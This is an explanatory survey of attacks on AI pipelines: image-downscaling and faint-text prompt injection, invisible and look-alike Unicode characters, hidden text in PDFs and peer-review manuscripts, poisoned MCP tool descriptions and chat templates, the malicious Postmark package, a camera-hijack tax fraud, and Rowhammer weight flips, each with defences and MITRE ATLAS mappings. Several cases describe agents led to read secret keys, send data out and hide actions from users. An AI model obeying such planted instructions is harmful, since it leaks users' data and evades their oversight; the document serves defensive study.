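Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test. Many real models take far larger inputs, and even the older LLaVA 1.5 uses 336 by 336 pixels. But the final size and the reduction factor change together in this experiment. An image 4,000 pixels wide that shrinks to 500 also has a reduction factor of 8, but leaves much more room for legible text. The low rates at 224 and 336 pixels therefore do not rule out attacks with larger original images.

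The images also seem to work differently from those in earlier scaling attacks, which relied on the resizer ignoring most of the pixels. Here, coarse areas of light and dark probably form the letters, and shrinking removes the fine texture that obscures them. This would explain why the defences from the classifier studies did not help. In a separate test of 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with either area scaling or median filtering. A person who stepped back from the screen might also be able to read the command. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the models miss the text at full size, not that it is invisible to people.

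The researchers also placed the images on a web page and asked AI agents to describe the picture, identify any hidden text and complete a task. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden command in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% in the baseline condition, but took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00%. GPT-4o reported the command in 30.33% of cases, up from 12.67%, and took such an action in 3.67%. If each rate covers all 300 cases, Gemini took 12 harmful actions and GPT-4o took 11, compared with 7 and 5 in the baseline condition. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The page displayed the images at their full 512 pixels, so the test did not control how much the agents' software shrank them. The study is good evidence that shrinking can reveal text to a model, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does not show reliable control of agents.

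### Faint text without any scaling

An attacker can also hide an instruction without using the resizer. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote text on ordinary photographs in a colour close to the background. Their software looked for a large, even area, such as pavement or water, averaged its colour and made the letters slightly brighter than that average. They tested GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the photograph.

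With bright purple text, two of the 12 instructions tested worked every time, and the least effective worked in 73% of trials. Fainter letters, 20 brightness levels above the background average, worked in 41% of trials. The rate rose to 64% when the instruction began by telling the model to ignore the objects in the picture, which the attacker had listed by name. With no difference in brightness, the rate fell to 18%. Blending each letter into the pixels beneath it hid the text better but never worked in more than 10% of trials.

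This 64% is not comparable to the 58.75% that Zhao and colleagues report, because one measures whether the model obeyed and the other whether it read the text. Nagaraja and colleagues also submitted each image without a written request, so the model had no user request to follow instead of the hidden instruction. GPT-4-turbo is much older than today's leading models, which may react differently.

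The faint text is in both the source file and the model input, whereas in the Gemini demonstration their content differs. The attack depends on the model detecting text that a person overlooks. Scaling partly avoids the trade-off between legibility and concealment, because the text can be faint in the large image and clear in the small one.

### Which defences address the mismatch

Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling and limiting the dimensions of uploaded images. If every accepted image already fits the model's input, attackers have no scaling step to exploit. A user with a larger image would have to shrink it before uploading it, and any hidden text that appeared would be visible on their screen. The limit must match the model's input size. If an application accepts images 2,000 pixels wide but the model provider shrinks them to 1,000, hidden text can still appear on the provider's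 server.

The firm advises against simply looking for the least vulnerable scaling method. This is more pessimistic than the results for classifiers, where area scaling forced attackers to make the hidden picture visible. But area scaling had almost no effect on Zhao and colleagues' images, which supports the firm's caution. A less vulnerable method still protects against the established attacks and is worth using where downscaling is unavoidable.

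Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the model input, even in command-line programs. This lets the user see the mismatch but does not remove it. The preview must show the image after all resizing, and if the model receives the image in parts, it must also include the shrunken overview. A preview does not help when an agent collects images from websites unsupervised. It also would not reveal the low-contrast text that Nagaraja and colleagues used, which stays faint in the model input.

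Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, software that can do part of this checking. It compares the text a model finds in the full-size image with the text the model finds in nine smaller versions, and rejects images where new text keeps appearing. In a test with 70 attack images, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless images. Against attackers who had adapted to it, the success rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. These rates depend heavily on what counts as finding the command. When a stricter judge required an exact match, the success rate in the first test was only 15.7% without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. ScaleGuard also needs ten views of every image, which could make it slow or expensive.

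Requiring confirmation before sensitive actions would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft, though it doesn't fix the mismatch. It also helps against instructions delivered in other ways, such as visible text in an image or on a website. This matters because audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, can also carry hidden prompts, according to *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), Black Hat Europe's summary of a later talk on the attack. The talk also recommends the action selector pattern, which limits the model to a fixed set of permitted actions.

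Users who receive many confirmation requests may approve them without reading. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents bypassed confirmation by changing the program's configuration, so the model must not be able to change the setting that requires confirmation. Confirmation also offers no protection if the hidden instruction only makes the model give false advice, because that requires no tool call.

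### Which ATLAS entries fit

The three prompt entries fit this method better than Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) does, because Gemini is a generative model that acted as an agent in the calendar test. T0065 covers writing the instruction, T0068 covers hiding it in the pixels, and T0051 covers getting Gemini to follow it. The injection is indirect because the instruction reached Gemini through an image the user supplied. The method still resembles T0043 in that the attacker modifies a source file so that the model receives something different.

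The faint text that Nagaraja and colleagues used would receive the same three entries, although it does not depend on preprocessing. An incident report should therefore name the scaling step separately, so that readers know the resizer needs attention. *Chameleon* is harder to classify. If its images mislead the model regardless of what the resizer does, the Black-Box Optimization sub-technique of T0043 describes the method more accurately than the prompt entries, despite the platform label.

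## Text that reads one way on screen and another way to the model

Text can differ between the screen and the model even without an image. Different sequences of code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters, can look identical when displayed, as with the two ways of storing "é". *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used such sequences to attack translation systems, content filters and other language software. Google Translate's English-to-Russian service translated "paypal" as "PayPal", but returned "папа", which means "father", when the researchers replaced the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

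*Fall of Giants* (2021) studied invisible characters as an attack on machine learning. It reports that in 2018 a security company found phishing emails that used these characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's filters. Later in 2021, Boucher and colleagues extended the idea to four kinds of text change and tested them on a range of models.

### Four ways to store the same word

The word "cat" normally consists of the code points U+0063, U+0061 and U+0074. The table shows four other ways to store text that appears as "cat" on screen. The tokens in the table come from a simplified tokeniser that splits a word at any character missing from its vocabulary and replaces that character with an "unknown" token.

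| Change | What the file contains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | c, a, t | "cat" |
| Invisible character | c, zero-width space (U+200B), a, t | "c", unknown, "at" |
| Look-alike character | c, Cyrillic а (U+0430), t | "c", unknown, "t" |
| Reordering | right-to-left override (U+202E), t, a, c | unknown, "tac" |
| Deletion | c, a, r, backspace (U+0008), t | "car", unknown, "t" |

Invisible characters have legitimate uses in formatting, and look-alikes exist because alphabets share letter shapes. Reordering controls help display text that mixes English with a right-to-left script such as Arabic or Hebrew. Deletion controls date from older systems in which a backspace was part of the text.

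The disguise can fail in some fonts and programs, because fonts determine how similar two letters look and some programs display characters that others hide. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 were invisible in all three. Deletion attacks are the hardest to deliver. Most programs leave out the deleted text when a user copies and pastes, so the attacker usually has to send the code points to the model directly.

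The mismatch arises because the renderer, the software that draws text on a screen, applies these controls, while a tokeniser typically treats them as ordinary characters. A renderer draws nothing for a zero-width space and reverses the letters after a right-to-left override. A tokeniser looks for each piece of the stored sequence in its vocabulary. Both programs can work as their developers intended, so the attack uses a crafted file x′ and leaves the preprocessing p unmodified.

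### What the 2021 tests found

Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services on five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and identifying emotions. They allowed up to five changes per text and chose them with differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs. It starts with random candidates, combines them over several rounds and keeps those that affect the output most. The search took an average of 18 seconds for a toxic comment and 432 seconds for a sentence to translate.

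Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. IBM's toxic-comment classifier rated one insult 96.8% likely to be toxic, but the altered version only 8.2%. Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75% across 250 toxic sentences. Invisible characters had no effect on this classifier or on the models that identify names and emotions.

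In the sentence-comparison task, the researchers tried to obtain each of the three possible answers. They succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with five changes, compared with about 33% for unaltered text, where one of the three target answers is already correct. The rate was almost the same, 79.6%, when they could see only the chosen answer and not its probability. The highest rate, 90.2%, was against the model that finds names, but that test was lenient because a single token with the target label counted as success, and the changes often split words into extra tokens.

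The translation tests on Google and Microsoft covered only 20 sentences each, although changes chosen for one service also worked on the other. Some changes, particularly reorderings, made an open translation model run more slowly. All these systems are at least five years old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's versions would perform.

### How much depends on the weights

In one example, a person sees "Send money to account 1234", but the file stores the digits in reverse after a right-to-left override. The French translation therefore gives the account as 4321. The model has translated its input correctly, so the error comes entirely from the difference between the displayed text and the stored text. Deletion characters also cause a mismatch, because the model receives letters that the person never sees.

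Such mismatches can also occur in software that has no learned weights. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes using reordering controls to make source code look one way to a human reviewer and another way to a compiler, the program that turns code into software. His disclosure led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories.

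The same file with look-alike letters can cause a content mismatch in one system and a model error in another, depending on the tokeniser. If the tokeniser replaces the Cyrillic letter in a word like "cat" with an unknown token, the letter is lost before the model runs, which is a content mismatch. Some tokenisers can represent any character, so their token IDs can be converted back into text that still looks like "cat". The model then receives everything the person saw, but in a form that was rare in its training data, so a wrong answer is a model error.

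The model also determines which changes do the most damage. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same search method against automated fact-checking and found that it often altered names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim. An input found this way is fitted to the learned function f_θ, like a classical adversarial example. Most of the attacks in *Bad Characters* therefore exploit both the encoding, which lets the attacker change the tokens without a visible trace, and the model, which handles those tokens poorly and gives the wrong answer.

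More recent measurements suggest that many models cope fairly well with odd characters that weren't chosen to do harm. *TokSuite* (2025), a benchmark of how tokenisers affect language models, found an average accuracy drop of 0.11 with look-alike letters in English. Invisible characters had almost no effect in Chinese but caused a drop of 0.24 in Farsi, which uses some of them in ordinary spelling.

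Classifiers with a narrow task can still be fragile. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector initially caught every sample. When the researchers replaced 5% of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the samples. With 20% replaced, it missed 41%, and replacing more characters did not change that rate.

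### Invisible instructions to language models

An attacker can also use invisible characters to spell out a whole instruction. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow one. The study used trivia questions with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. It encoded the instruction either as zero-width characters, with eight for each letter, or as Unicode tag characters, which include an invisible counterpart for each English letter. The study covers 8,308 outputs.

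Models with no tools and no hint that the text contained a message complied at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run Python code but still had no hint, they complied 0% to 11% of the time. When they could run Python and the prompt explained the encoding, compliance reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Many of the successful models wrote a short program to decode the characters.

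An attacker who controls only a document can't normally add such hints to the model's instructions, so the high rates mainly show what the models can decode. Graves notes that the danger is greater if the attacker also controls a tool description or plugin the model reads.

The results also depended on the provider. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the zero-width messages but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every message in tag characters and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects differences in tokenisers or training data but did not inspect either. The hidden characters must survive tokenisation before a model can decode them, and whether the model then follows the message depends on its weights. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to comply, but Claude Sonnet 4 more likely.

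### Documents with two contents

PDF, HTML and Office files give an attacker more options because they contain instructions for displaying text as well as the text itself. A parser usually extracts characters from the file without drawing the page, while optical character recognition (OCR) reads the text from a picture of the page. The two methods can therefore produce different model inputs from the same document, and either input can differ from what a reader notices.

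A parser can extract white text on a white page, but OCR and human readers should detect nothing. HTML comments can also be absent from the displayed page but present in the raw text that a model receives, according to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test files for hidden prompts. An attacker can also alter a font so that the page displays one letter where the file stores another. The parser extracts the stored letters, so its output differs from the words a reader sees.

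Hidden text can contain false claims as well as instructions. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report in Word format with a false security certification in hidden text. Two common extraction tools, markitdown and python-docx, pass the certification on as ordinary content, so the model may repeat it in a summary for someone who checked the report and never saw the claim.

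A document can also show the reader something that the model never receives. Some tools that extract text from Word files leave out headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. An attacker could put a critical condition in a visible footer so that the model's summary would omit it.

Ordinary documents contain many of the same features. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) checked 2,000 spreadsheets, 2,000 Word files and 263 presentations for them. Five features, including hidden columns and text descriptions of images, each appeared in between 2.75% and 16.5% of the relevant files. A filter that rejected every document with a hidden column or an image description would block many legitimate files. Other features, such as hidden sheets and outdated stored values in spreadsheets, were rare enough to be useful warning signs.

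### Hidden prompts in peer review

In June 2025, readers found prompts hidden in the text of several scientific preprints. The prompts were apparently meant to influence language models that peer reviewers might use.

Tests of such prompts have given conflicting results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of the simple prompts on GPT-4o and found no convincing effect. The model mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and it rated the papers highly even without the prompt. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites an increase in review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in its own test, hidden prompts changed nothing when the user asked for critical comments. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written reviews, describes an experiment with 26 rejected papers and four commercial models in which carefully written prompts reliably changed the tone of the review.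 Differences in the prompts' wording and the users' requests probably explain much of the disagreement.

Preprocessing can also stop the attack by accident. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added tiny white text to the conclusions of rejected papers. One review system usually cut off the conclusion to fit its model's input limit, so the hidden prompt might never have reached the model. For that system, the researchers instead inserted the prompt directly into the model's input. The result shows how the model responded to the prompt, but not whether the attack would work with an actual PDF.

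The machine-learning conference ICML ran the largest trial. It put hidden instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers for its 2026 meeting, so that a review written by a language model would contain telltale signs. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules, and rejected just under 500 papers over these violations. Hidden text in a PDF therefore reached and influenced models in ordinary use. The success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model without being caught. In ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers say that the method is easy to circumvent and may catch only the most careless users.

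### Defences and their costs

Unicode normalisation does not reverse any of the changes in the "cat" table. Even the compatibility forms, NFKC and NFKD, do not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats these as different letters. They also leave zero-width spaces and reordering controls in place.

For look-alikes, a developer needs a separate table that maps each unusual character to its common counterpart. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of easily confused characters, but Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task. Applying such a table to every text would also damage genuine Russian, where the Cyrillic "а" is correct. To avoid this, a program could check only words that mix alphabets, but it would miss words written entirely in look-alikes.

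Removing invisible characters stops attacks that rely on them, but some languages and emoji need those characters. Farsi uses the zero-width non-joiner to control how letters connect, Indic scripts use joiners too, and many emoji join several symbols with a zero-width joiner. Without it, a family emoji displays as separate people. Graves recommends filtering only the tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences, though the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters.

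Removing reordering and deletion controls can leave the mismatch in place. If a program strips the override from the bank example just before tokenisation, the person still sees 1234 and the model still receives 4321. The program must either put the digits in the order shown on the screen or remove the control before displaying the text, so that the person also sees 4321. It must also apply each backspace by deleting the character before it. If it removes only the backspace, text displayed as "cat" reaches the model as "cart".

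A more general defence is to render the text as an image and read it back with OCR. In the 2021 tests, this stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alike characters. OCR errors also lowered the quality of translations of unaltered text by 6.2%.

Rendering a document's pages as images and reading them with OCR removes text that exists only in the parser's output. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) compared this approach with faster ones. A PDF tool's safety filter removed text of almost zero size and text on hidden layers, but it did not check whether the extracted words matched the displayed page, so an attacker could still change the model's answer by adding a hidden suffix to a visible code. A scanner that inspected the file's structure took less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on average, while rendering and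 OCR took more than 20 seconds. A service could scan every file and reserve OCR for suspicious ones.

OCR has weaknesses too. It may pick up very faint text that a person overlooks, and it is also open to image-scaling attacks if the software shrinks the page image before reading it. Showing users the extracted text, like showing them a preview of a downscaled image, would reveal many of these differences, but few people would compare a long document line by line.

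### Which ATLAS entries fit

An attack on a text classifier falls under Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) and, if the attacker aims to get past the classifier, also under Evade AI Model (T0015). The search in *Bad Characters* belongs under the Black-Box Optimization sub-technique because it queries the model to find changes that the model handles badly. If an attacker swaps a few letters by hand and tries the result, Manual Modification fits better.

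A hidden instruction to a language model falls under the same three MITRE prompt entries as the Gemini attack: T0065, T0068 and the indirect form of T0051. The false certification contains no instruction, so T0051 does not fit. Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066) is closer, because it covers content that an attacker writes to be retrieved by a system and mislead a user. But T0066 is meant for documents in a searchable collection, so it fits less well if a user uploads the file directly. T0068 also applies to the certification, because it covers hiding retrieval content as well as prompts. None of these entries describes the condition in the footer, where the attacker relies on the model never receiving the text.

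## When a component in the pipeline is under the attacker's control

In the attacks on images and text described so far, the attacker prepared a file that unmodified software turned into something else. An attacker who controls part of the software has an easier task, because that component can change or replace any data that passes through it. The source file x can then be ordinary, and the model receives the altered pipeline's output p′(x) instead of p(x).

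### The camera hijack in Shanghai

Two people in China used this kind of control to get into a government tax system. MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as a camera hijack against the Shanghai tax office's facial recognition service. The pair created a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and, by MITRE's account, fraudulently collected $77 million. A security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported the case.

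ATLAS divides the attack into eight steps and assigns a technique to each.

1. The attackers bought identity details and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market (T0087).
2. They used the stolen identities to register accounts in the tax system (T0021).
3. They bought customised low-end mobile phones (T0008.001).
4. They obtained modified versions of the Android operating system and a virtual camera app, which supplies a video to other apps in place of the phone's real camera (T0016.001).
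5. They obtained software that turned the still photographs into videos, with effects such as blinking eyes (T0016.000).
6. They used the virtual camera to play a video to the facial recognition service (T0047).
7. The service accepted the video, so the attackers could impersonate the victim. This is Evade AI Model (T0015).
8. They sent the invoices, which ATLAS records as financial harm (T0048.000).

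Neither Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) nor any other technique from the AI Attack Staging tactic is on the list. The video is the closest thing to crafted data, but ATLAS records only the software that made it.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* also describes photographs from an online black market. It gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. A forged invoice can earn its seller much less than its face value, so the attackers' income may have been far smaller. A MITRE (2023) fact sheet used a third description, "losses of over $77 million". The most cautious reading is that the invoices had a face value of about $76 million or $77 million. The newspaper was relaying another report, which may have shared a source with the ATLAS entry, so the close match between the figures is only modest confirmation.

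The attackers owned the phones, so they did not have to break into anyone else's device. But the tax service relied on each phone to send a picture of whoever was in front of it, which made the phone's camera software the first component of the pipeline. The virtual camera did not use input from the lens, so p′(x) was the same video whatever x was. An engineer who examined only the server would find intact software and a fake video, and might mistake this for an ordinary attack with a crafted file.

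The case also combines a content mismatch with a probable model error. The video showed the face of the person whose identity the attackers had stolen, so the system matched that face correctly. If the service also checked for a live person, as the simulated blinking suggests, it wrongly accepted an animated photograph.

Camera hijacks have since become easier. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, ATLAS accepted a case from iProov, an identity-verification company, whose testers replaced the live feed in software. KYC ("know your customer") refers to the identity checks that banks and similar companies carry out. MITRE says the testers swapped faces in real time and used an Android app that works on genuine phones without a modified operating system, so they didn't need the special phones and Android versions in the Shanghai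 case. Another ATLAS case involves ProKYC, a paid tool that creates a fake identity document and a matching selfie video, then replaces the camera feed with the video. In both cases, ATLAS lists making the deepfake as a separate technique (T0088) and again leaves out T0043.

### Poisoned data and poisoned tools

An AI agent receives much of its input from tools, which search databases, read email or call other services. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A lookup tool fetches a supplier's account number from a database, and a payment tool sends the money. An attacker who wants the payment could interfere in four places, and ATLAS has a separate entry for each.

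| What the attacker changes | What happens | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record in the database | The lookup tool faithfully returns a false number | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Feasible |
| The lookup tool's response | The database has the right number, but the tool returns a false one | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (T0110.002) | Feasible |
| The lookup tool's description | Text in the description tells the agent to use a different account | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (T0110.000) | Demonstrated |
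| The payment tool's code | The agent requests the right payment, but the tool changes the destination | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (T0110.001) | Realized |

"Feasible" is the lowest of the three maturity grades. The parent entry, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110), also has the grade "Realized". All these entries apply only to agents. MITRE created the parent in March 2026 and added the three sub-techniques at the end of July.

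In the first two rows, the model may receive the same text, so an investigator cannot tell from the model input which attack took place and has to compare the tool's response with the stored record. If the two match, the tool worked properly and someone altered the data, so the input has the form p(x′). If they differ, the tool or something after it made the change, which gives p′(x).

This comparison is harder when another company runs the tool on its own server. A customer who receives a false answer cannot see whether the server read a false record or invented the answer. T0110.002 also requires the tool to alter its result deliberately, which an outsider may be unable to prove. Related entries cover data that reaches the agent by other routes, such as Drive-by Compromise (T0078), which MITRE suggests when the agent reads a page directly from the attacker's website.

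The low grade for T0099 probably understates the risk, because ATLAS lists some very similar attacks under other techniques. Researchers from the security company Zenity emailed false bank details for a supplier to an organisation using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant's search database automatically took in all received email, so a user who searched for the supplier's details could get the false ones. MITRE lists this under the poisoning of retrieval databases (T0070) and the use of a public-facing application (T0093). In a case from June 2026, Microsoft researchers placed instructions in GitHub content that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action fetched. The model read a secret key from its environment and wrote it out in a disguised form. Anthropic had already fixed the flaw in May. In both demonstrations, working software delivered the attacker's text unchanged.

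### Descriptions and templates that the user does not see

Before an agent can use a tool, the model must read a description of what the tool does. MITRE notes that the model may receive more of this text than the user interface displays. A poisoned description can therefore cause a content mismatch, much like hidden text in a document.

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that also connected Gemini CLI to Zapier. The tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private login keys and a configuration file that often contains passwords for other tools, and to conceal its extra actions from the user. The agent sent the contents to the tool's server by putting them in an unnecessary input field. Such an attack may work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. If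 the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together, instructions in one description can change how it uses another tool.

In a January 2026 test, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned "skill", a package of instructions and abilities, for the personal assistant ClawdBot (now OpenClaw). The skill contained a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command and contact his server. O'Reilly counted 16 users who downloaded and ran the skill within eight hours, and he used the access only to warn people. MITRE warns that the registries where people share such tools may be largely unregulated and contain many poisoned ones.

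An attacker can also change the software that assembles a prompt. Many language models come with a chat template, a short piece of code that combines the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the text the model receives. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered templates to insert an attacker's instructions when certain words or situations appeared, without changing the models' weights. The researchers tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, using four programs for running them. They changed the models' answers, redirected agents' use of tools, stole data and inserted code of their choosing into generated software.

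The poisoned template is a clear example of p′(x). The user's message is ordinary and the model's weights are unchanged, so an investigator would find nothing wrong by checking either. They would have to examine the template or the complete text it produced.

### The Postmark email tool

Implementation poisoning can work without misleading the model. The best-documented example is a fake version of the MCP server for Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. The real server lets an AI assistant send emails and use templates on a company's behalf.

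Postmark published its server on GitHub but had not registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. A developer using the name "phanpak" copied the official code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi Security, which discovered the attack, says the package worked as expected for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, contained one additional line of code that added the developer's address as a blind copy (BCC) recipient of every email the tool sent.

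When an assistant used the tool to send an invoice to a customer, the attacker received it too. The model interpreted the user's request correctly and called the right tool with the right recipient. The change happened after the model produced its output, so even a perfectly robust model would have leaked the same emails.

ATLAS also lists this case under AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), in which an attacker builds up a user base with a harmless product and then releases a malicious update. MITRE says the package was downloaded more than 1,000 times per week before the update. Other accounts make a long build-up doubtful. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643, so at most one full week could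 have exceeded 1,000. The package may therefore have gained many of its users after it became malicious.

These figures don't measure how many organisations lost email, because one user can download a package several times and some who download it never use it. The developer had already deleted the package from npm when Koi Security published its report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates to 25 September. Copies that people had already installed could still send emails to the attacker after the deletion.

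MITRE's entry excludes packages that merely deliver conventional malware, but the Postmark copy qualifies because it changed the operation that the tool claimed to perform. One could still argue that it was ordinary malicious software and had little to do with AI, since the same line in any email program would have had the same effect. In practice, though, the agent made a difference because it could send many messages without anyone reviewing each one.

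### Defences from software security

Adversarial training does not repair a compromised component, so the main defences are those that organisations already use for other software, though each leaves some gaps.

Provenance means knowing where a component came from and who has changed it. MITRE recommends an AI bill of materials, a full list of the parts used to build a system. In the Postmark case, checking the publisher would have shown that the npm package did not come from the company. But in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman says that MCP servers stay out of asset inventories and don't go through the risk assessments that companies require for other suppliers.

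A digital signature lets a computer check who published a piece of code and whether anyone has altered it since. A checksum, a short value computed from a file, shows whether the file differs from an approved version. If an attacker replaced a trusted image library on a server, either check would detect the change, but neither proves that the publisher is honest. The developer of the false Postmark package could have signed version 1.0.16 too. An organisation can reduce this risk by staying on a version it has reviewed and inspecting each update before installing it.

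Even an official release can contain an attacker's code. In July 2025, someone used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add malicious instructions to Amazon's Q extension for a code editor. Amazon included them in version 1.84.0, so checking the extension's publisher would not have revealed the problem. The instructions told an AI agent to delete files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented the code from running. A token with narrower permissions might have stopped the attacker from adding the instructions.

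Amazon's mistake was to violate least privilege, the rule that each person or program should have only the permissions it needs. The rule also limits what a poisoned tool can reach. For example, an email tool that can't read the disk can't steal the user's login keys. Least privilege would not have stopped the Postmark copy, which needed permission to send email. Restricting the tool's network connections would probably not have helped either, if the blind copies left through Postmark's own service.

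Requiring confirmation, which could have stopped the theft of calendar data from Gemini CLI, also fails here. The user would see and approve the correct recipient, and the tool would add the other recipient afterwards. A log of the agent's requests would look normal for the same reason. To detect the theft, a separate program has to compare the message the agent requested with the one that left the company. MITRE recommends validating tools' inputs and outputs outside the agent, which could include this comparison.

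Camera data needs a similar check at the source. MITRE suggests several independent sensors, such as an ordinary camera combined with infrared or depth sensors. On a phone the attacker controls, however, all the readings may pass through the compromised operating system, which could falsify them. An authenticated sensor offers better protection. The camera hardware signs each picture with a secret key the operating system cannot read, and the server rejects pictures without a valid signature. A virtual camera could not produce that signature, but an attacker could still point the real camera at a screen, so the service would also need to detect deepfakes.

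None of this protects against T0099, where the tool is genuine but the data it retrieves is poisoned. The defence there is to control who can edit the data and to record changes. MITRE also advises limiting an agent's use of tools once it has read untrusted material. ATLAS's distinction between a poisoned source and a poisoned tool is useful in practice because replacing the lookup tool would not correct a false account number in the database.

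### Whether compromised code "crafts" data

MITRE's own classification suggests that "Craft Adversarial Data" (T0043) is the wrong name for most of these attacks. Its ATLAS catalogue does not list the technique for the tax fraud, the two later camera cases or the Postmark theft. MITRE uses "adversarial" more loosely in its publicity, where the 2023 fact sheet calls the tax fraud "an adversarial attack".

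The Postmark case does not involve adversarial data under any reading of "input", because the attacker changed only what happened after the model's output. A lookup tool that alters its response and a poisoned chat template do change the model's input. The result could be called adversarial data if "input" means what the model receives, though that description leaves out the compromised component, which will keep altering other inputs until someone removes it. The entries for tool poisoning and prompt construction identify the component and, unlike T0043, apply to agents and generative models.

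The camera hijack is closer, because the attackers prepared a video for the model. But MITRE treats deepfakes and adversarial data as separate means of evasion, and the video was a convincing fake, not an altered input that a person and the model would interpret differently.

Some attacks would fit both descriptions. A compromised image library could add a small change, computed from a classifier's weights, to every photograph it decodes. The photographs would be ordinary files, but each model input would be a classical adversarial example. The attacker would have crafted data in the usual sense and used compromised code to deliver it, so an incident report would need T0043 for the computation and a supply-chain entry for the library.

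## Attacks that change the weights

An attacker can change the model's weights without changing the file or the preprocessing. The output is then f_θ′(p(x)), where θ′ is the altered weights. The attacker can produce θ′ by editing the stored weights directly or by interfering with training.

### One bit in one weight

A full-precision model stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the mantissa, a fraction from 0 up to almost 1. The value of the weight is

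(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa).

A weight of 0.75 has a sign bit of 0, an exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a mantissa of 0.5, which gives 2^−1 × 1.5. The table shows what happens when one of the 32 bits changes.

| Bit that changes | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10^38 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second mantissa bit | 0.875 |

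Flipping the highest exponent bit raises the exponent from 126 to 254, which multiplies the weight by 2^128. The result is close to the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38. A model multiplies its weights by other values and adds up the products, so one weight of this size can dominate the sum.

Attackers can cause such flips through a weakness in memory chips called Rowhammer. A chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program accesses one row extremely often, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip a bit there. The program can therefore alter data it has no permission to write. Modern chips monitor for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade this protection.

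### GPUHammer: a model that fails for everyone

Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs) with their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on such a GPU. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out.

The researchers assumed that the attacker shares the GPU with the victim, runs programs without special privileges and can influence where the victim's model lies in memory. They also assumed that the GPU's error correction was off. In each attempt, the model's position in memory shifted by a random distance, so the vulnerable bit fell in a different weight each time rather than in a particular one the attack was aiming at.

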